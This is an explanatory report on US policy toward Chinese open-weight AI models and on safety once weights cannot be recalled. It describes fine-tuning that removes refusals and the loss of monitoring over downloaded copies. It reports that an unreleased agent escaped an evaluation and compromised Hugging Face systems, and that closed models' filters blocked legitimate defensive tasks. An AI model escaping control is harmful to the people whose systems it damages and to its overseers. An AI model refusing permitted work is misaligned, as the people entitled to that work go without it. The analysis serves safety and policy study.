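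David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, made the main argument against restrictions in July, writing that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' sources said American alternatives were limited at best. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, taking a similar position, that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips to companies that host models from any country, and OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest on the other side.

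*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every developer's models. Testing would address dangerous behaviour whatever country a model comes from, but not dependence on a foreign supplier, which even a safe model can create.

Within days of the first report, administration officials were defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable. In early August, the White House completed a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release,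 according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the options discussed that summer had included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October its new defences against copying had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to step in.

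### Why downloaded weights are hard to ban

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights a week after Axios reported the revived push for restrictions. Developers anywhere, including in the United States, could then copy and redistribute them, as Feng (2026) noted in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. A later law can forbid Americans from using the files, but it can't remove them from drives in other countries or stop someone from posting them under a new name. Uko (2026) says in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that this could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

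Enforcement would still work against many ordinary users. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, so most customers reach it through a fairly small number of hosts, which advertise what they sell. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues more generally that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A hosting ban would stop a start-up from buying Kimi K3 by the token much more easily than it would stop a determined group with its own machines. Small models that run on a laptop lack this chokepoint because their users don't need a host.

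The Entity List seems poorly suited to restricting American use of Chinese AI models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans use its models openly, although Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access. Amazon sells the models through its cloud, and Coinbase's chief executive posted about the company's use of GLM 5.2, according to Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. The list controls what Americans send to a company, and they send nothing when they download files the company has already published.

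Sanctions could go further by blocking the agreement that a large American host needs to sell Kimi K3. Hosts of models under Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence need no such agreement. Moonshot AI wrote its revenue clause to earn money from American clouds, but the clause also makes Kimi K3 easier for the US government to restrict.

### The position in December

By early December 2026, American companies could still lawfully use Chinese open-weight models. The restrictions under way mostly concerned the government's own purchases.

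The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June, which bars them from US defence contracts but not from other business in the country (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*). In November, the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews, not because of Alibaba's models.

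Two bills before Congress would go further. One of them, the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company with a Kimi-based product could lose its federal customers even if it had never dealt with Moonshot AI.

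Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from buying, deploying or using models from a list of developers that includes Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Zhou reports that it also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This would include a renamed Chinese model, if someone could prove its origin. It could also raise questions about natively multimodal and adapted models from friendly countries. For example, Naver's HyperCLOVA X 32B Think is South Korean but uses a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder is a small part of the network, but the model can't process images without it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the model is "substantially derived" from Alibaba's.

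A defence contractor that wanted open weights and image input would then have few large models to choose from. The bill would rule out Kimi K3 and Qwen, and Meta's use policy for Muse Spark Open reportedly prohibits military uses. Ergo doesn't accept images. That leaves mainly Inkling and, if its licence permits the work, Mistral Large 4.

Reuters reported on 18 November that the Treasury and the White House science office had considered requiring private companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two days later the House committees published twelve recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use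 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Disclosure would be much easier to enforce than a ban, but it depends on companies knowing what they use. A firm that buys a chatbot from a supplier may not know which model the supplier adapted. Even the government has had trouble following the limits its officials have set. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

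## What changes for safety when weights cannot be recalled

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic could do this because every request to Claude passes through machines that it controls or authorises. Moonshot AI couldn't impose a similar rule on people who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

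### What a developer controls before and after release

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses several kinds of control.

| | Model hosted by its developer | Downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | The developer can check requests and answers | Only whoever runs the copy can |
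| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | There is no account to close |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Users can't switch them off | Optional |
| Updates | One change reaches every user | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Impossible |
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present at first, but removable |
| Knowledge left out of training | Missing | Missing until someone adds it |

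Inference providers can still monitor customers, filter requests and close accounts. But each provider decides how strict to be, and a group that runs the model itself on rented machines avoids these controls.

Smaller models are easier to run without outside monitoring. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, and outsiders cannot monitor a model running on local machines like these.

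### Refusals trained into the weights

Post-training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but someone who can change the weights can weaken that behaviour with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while scores on ordinary tests held up. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of further training or fewer could consistently undo the methods available at the time.

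Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without external filters. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta still recommends that companies add their own guardrails. Lambert thinks the extra training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. That is a small loss for a company whose customers might type harmful requests into its chatbot. The training probably offers much less protection against someone willing to retrain the model, and Meta's announcement doesn't report how much further training the refusals can withstand.

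According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, the company could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology when it tested a hosted version of Muse Spark without safeguards. Safeguards brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" for a model that people used through Meta's own chat service. Meta has described filtering the training data, safety training and monitoring live traffic for Muse Spark. The effects of filtering and safety training can carry over to a downloaded copy, but Meta can't monitor how that copy is used.

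Meta says Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release, and it put detailed results in the model card. It had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights. Such a report is most useful before release, because a company can correct a mistake that outsiders find in it if the model is hosted, but cannot recall weights it has already released.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

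A model can't easily give dangerous instructions that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and by another model, could then select which of the rest to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more terms, about 8% of the main training set.

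The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Their ignorance substantially withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training defences withstood.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A well-funded group could afford the computation, though it would also need the text and the skill to use it. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. No combination of defences tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and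 supplied the information.

OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not halved. This is compatible with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove a whole subject, because half as many biology documents may still contain each important fact many times. The OpenAI comparison was also between two different models, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

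Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Few customers need a model to know about dangerous pathogens, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer that removed everything useful to hackers would damage the coding ability it sells.

### What images, sound and video change

A model may refuse a typed request but answer the same request when it appears in a photograph or recording, especially if most of its safety training used text. Developers of multimodal models therefore have to test each kind of input.

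Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a test that pairs harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones to check whether Inkling refuses the first and answers the second. The test covers text, images and audio in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models, which is a modest standard because some of them refuse little.

Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 gives scores on ten image and video benchmarks but has no section on safety.

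Training data is also harder to filter when it includes pictures. O'Brien and colleagues could approve most documents with a simple word search, but a scanned page or diagram has no words to search until another program converts it to text. Deciding which pictures to remove is a bigger obstacle than the computation, because a diagram may be harmless in a textbook and dangerous beside a particular set of instructions. Running an encoder the size of Kimi K3's over 2 billion large images would take roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations, about 0.1% of Inkling's pre-training. If a developer filters only text, the material it removes could remain in scanned documents.

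Image input gives users another way to supply information that a filtered model lacks. It can also make a model more helpful in a laboratory, since a novice may be able to photograph a failed experiment but not describe what went wrong. OpenAI's usual biology tests include a multimodal test of virology troubleshooting. Because gpt-oss reads only text, its results are a poor guide to the worst case for a model like Kimi K3.

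Video adds work for whoever hosts the model. A filter that checks one frame in a hundred takes little compute but can miss something that appears for a second, and the soundtrack needs a separate check. Most of the large models discussed here produce only text, so their release adds little directly to the supply of fake photographs and video.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers often measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, but for open weights this mostly measures the model before anyone has altered it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) instead examines whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

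Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker, a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking competitions.

On OpenAI's internal evaluations, the altered models scored lower overall than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. In biology, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one internal test and lower on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company released it.

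Testing what a model can do after further training is a much better safety test than counting refusals, but the result depends on the attacker's assumed budget. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a released model can improve with more training. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July, government evaluators had just found its hacking skills significantly below those of the best closed models. Moonshot AI then used much more computation on post-training to make K3.1 Pro, which reached the level of a restricted Anthropic model. Few attackers have Moonshot AI's staff or chips, but another AI company or a government might.

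Thinking Machines Lab used a less demanding version of the same idea for Inkling. According to Nvidia's page for the model, the tests included variants with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. Suppressing refusals reveals abilities the model already has, whereas OpenAI's method also tries to add new ones. Thinking Machines Lab also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested dangerous scientific and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

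A copy of the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the much smaller Muse Glimmer moderate or lower in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in loss of control. It marks the cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings as "inferred".

### Harm compared with what already exists

A dangerous ability in a new model doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, because people may already have it from other sources. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

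marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes harm from closed models, earlier open-weight models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. When OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss, it found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

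By this reasoning, Muse Spark Open added fairly little risk. Lambert ranks it below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which people could already download. It may still have added some risk from people who have two desktop computers but no access to a data centre. The leading open-weight model at any time carries the most marginal risk, and lately that has usually been a Chinese model. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 nevertheless contains much less about safety than Meta or Thinking Machines Lab published for weaker models.

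The comparison has a weakness when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose each new model scores four points higher on a test of dangerous abilities than the best one already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own step small, but after five releases the score has risen by 20 points. OpenAI separately asks whether a model reaches High, which partly guards against this because that threshold stays the same when competing models improve.

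Evaluators also have to choose the right version of a closed model for comparison. The US and UK institutes usually test closed models with some safeguards switched off, which is sensible for measuring ability. But most attackers face the public versions, which have filters and monitoring. An open-weight model that is less capable than Claude can therefore still add risk if it helps with something the public version of Claude would block.

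### Government tests of Chinese models

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several Chinese open-weight models for hacking ability. The main sources are AISI's July comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI and CAISI's joint study of Kimi K3, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

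| Model | Date of results | Comparison with closed models | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | July | Like Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks, worse on a simulated network | Occasional refusals, easily overcome |
| GLM-5.2 | July | Like Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | Refused most openly malicious questions but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
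| Kimi K3 | July | Well below the newest models | Did not prevent attempted attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | Like Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks | No refusals |

One of the simulated networks has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

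UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on newer and better-protected networks. The model completed the easiest in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network. A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be luck, so the results are good evidence that the models are comparable but don't show which is better.

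The simulated networks had no human defenders, and UK AISI says the results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. The networks of small organisations with old software and no security staff are more like the simulated ones.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to hijack it through malicious emails and documents better than other open-weight models did. That resistance protects the model's users, who usually have no reason to remove it. But GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. CAISI checked how willing and detailed the answers were but not whether they were correct, so this result is stronger evidence of weak refusals than of real help for an attacker.

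### Whether the lag gives defenders time

Some people accept the risk of open weights because closed developers usually reach a dangerous ability first. Those developers can restrict it to trusted users, who find and repair weaknesses before an open-weight model catches up. In July, UK AISI called the time until an open-weight model catches up a preparation time and put it at four to seven months for hacking.

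Anthropic released Mythos 5 with restricted access in June, and Moonshot AI published the weights of a comparable model in early November, so defenders had about five months to prepare. They had somewhat longer to prepare for the general danger, since two closed models had shown unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April.

Five months is long enough to fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself, but much too short to replace the computers in a hospital or a factory, where old systems can stay in use for years. Defenders also need access to the restricted model while its advantage lasts. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, so defenders abroad could not use it while the order applied.

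The next period of open-weight models catching up with closed ones has already begun. UK AISI reported in early December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the hardest network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Falling costs also help attackers. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost the same and 30% of attempts succeed, an attacker would spend about $140 per success. Defenders can use the same cheap models to look for flaws, but they have to fix every serious one because an attacker needs only one that works.

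The argument is weaker for biology. Human bodies cannot be patched like software, and developing vaccines or expanding hospitals can take years. Closed developers began adding protections well over a year ago. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to obtain or produce biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry the same year.

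Open-weight models now exceed those systems in general ability, so some have probably also reached their level in biology. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. A novice using such a model might still not be able to carry out the work, because equipment, materials and practical skill remain obstacles. The lag between closed and open-weight models may have delayed open access to this knowledge, but there is little evidence that societies used the delay to build the defences that take longer to develop.

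Testing before release could make better use of the time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results four days before the weights came out. UK AISI published its K3.1 Pro results about a month after that model's weights came out, which was too late to affect the decision to release them, though the results could still warn defenders.

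### How open weights help with safety

Anyone can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could test a fixed version and keep its private questions from Z.ai. The security company Irregular did the same with Kimi K3, according to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and found the model particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Defenders learned more from this than from the poor exploit-writing score in the government tests.

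Some safety research needs access to model weights, including part of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on filtered and unfiltered data so other researchers can study how the filtering changes a model. People who run an open-weight model can also read all of its written reasoning, whereas outsiders often see only part of a closed model's. Anthropic's new defences against copying further reduce what outsiders can see, which may protect its business but hinder outside safety research.

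Defenders also benefit from running open-weight models privately. A company investigating a break-in can use one on its own machines to analyse logs that may contain passwords and customer data, without sending them to another firm. In July, an unreleased OpenAI agent went out of control during an evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defensive response. The incident also shows that keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent it from causing harm.

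Filters on closed models can block legitimate defensive work. On Moonshot AI's 80-task coding benchmark, which included some cybersecurity tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguard blocked ten. Moonshot AI designed the benchmark and competes with the developers of both models, and it didn't report in its model card how many of those tasks were defensive. Still, a security team responding to an attack could lose a closed model's help if a filter mistakes its work for hacking, so it has good reason to keep an open-weight model available.

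Open weights also limit the power of the companies and governments that control closed models. Users abroad had no say when Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Mythos, but they can keep Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever Washington, Beijing or Moonshot AI decides. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Meta nonetheless keeps its own best model closed, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, attributes to security and performance.

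Releasing weights alone spreads power unevenly, because a large company or a government can run thousands of copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while most individuals can't run one. Release does most to limit the concentration of power when many independent hosts offer the model, or when smaller organisations can afford the machines to run it.

The case for release is therefore stronger for some abilities than others. Open access to a good programming model greatly helps defenders, researchers and small firms, though it also raises the risk of hacking. Very few people outside specialist laboratories would benefit from detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so developers lose little by filtering it out before release.

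### Who pays for misuse

A developer gains customers, reputation and perhaps licence income from releasing a model. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital, its patients and its insurer bear most of the losses. Licences usually disclaim liability, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. Taxpayers also pay for much of the testing that developers haven't published.

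Developers have too little reason to delay a risky release when other people bear the costs. But developers also don't collect most of the benefits, including lower prices at other hosts and research by outsiders, so economics alone can't settle whether companies release too much or too little. There is still an economic case for making developers pay for more of the safety testing, since they decide when to publish.

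Hosting providers could also bear some of the cost. A provider with paying customers can check who they are and watch for obvious attacks, and a court can locate the provider if it ignores those attacks. But strict liability would make hosting more expensive, and the most dangerous users could still run the weights themselves.

Licence bans on harmful use do little to stop people who intend harm. Someone prepared to break the law by attacking a company won't be put off by breaching a contract, and the developer usually can't see the violation. Moonshot AI has even less to enforce, because the Kimi K3 License has no list of banned uses.

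Bans have more effect on law-abiding firms, which have lawyers and something to lose. A ban gives a host clear grounds for closing an account and may discourage a company from building a harmful product openly. But it can also discourage useful work. Because of Meta's reported ban on critical-infrastructure uses, a water company might decide against using Muse Spark Open to look for weaknesses in its own control systems.
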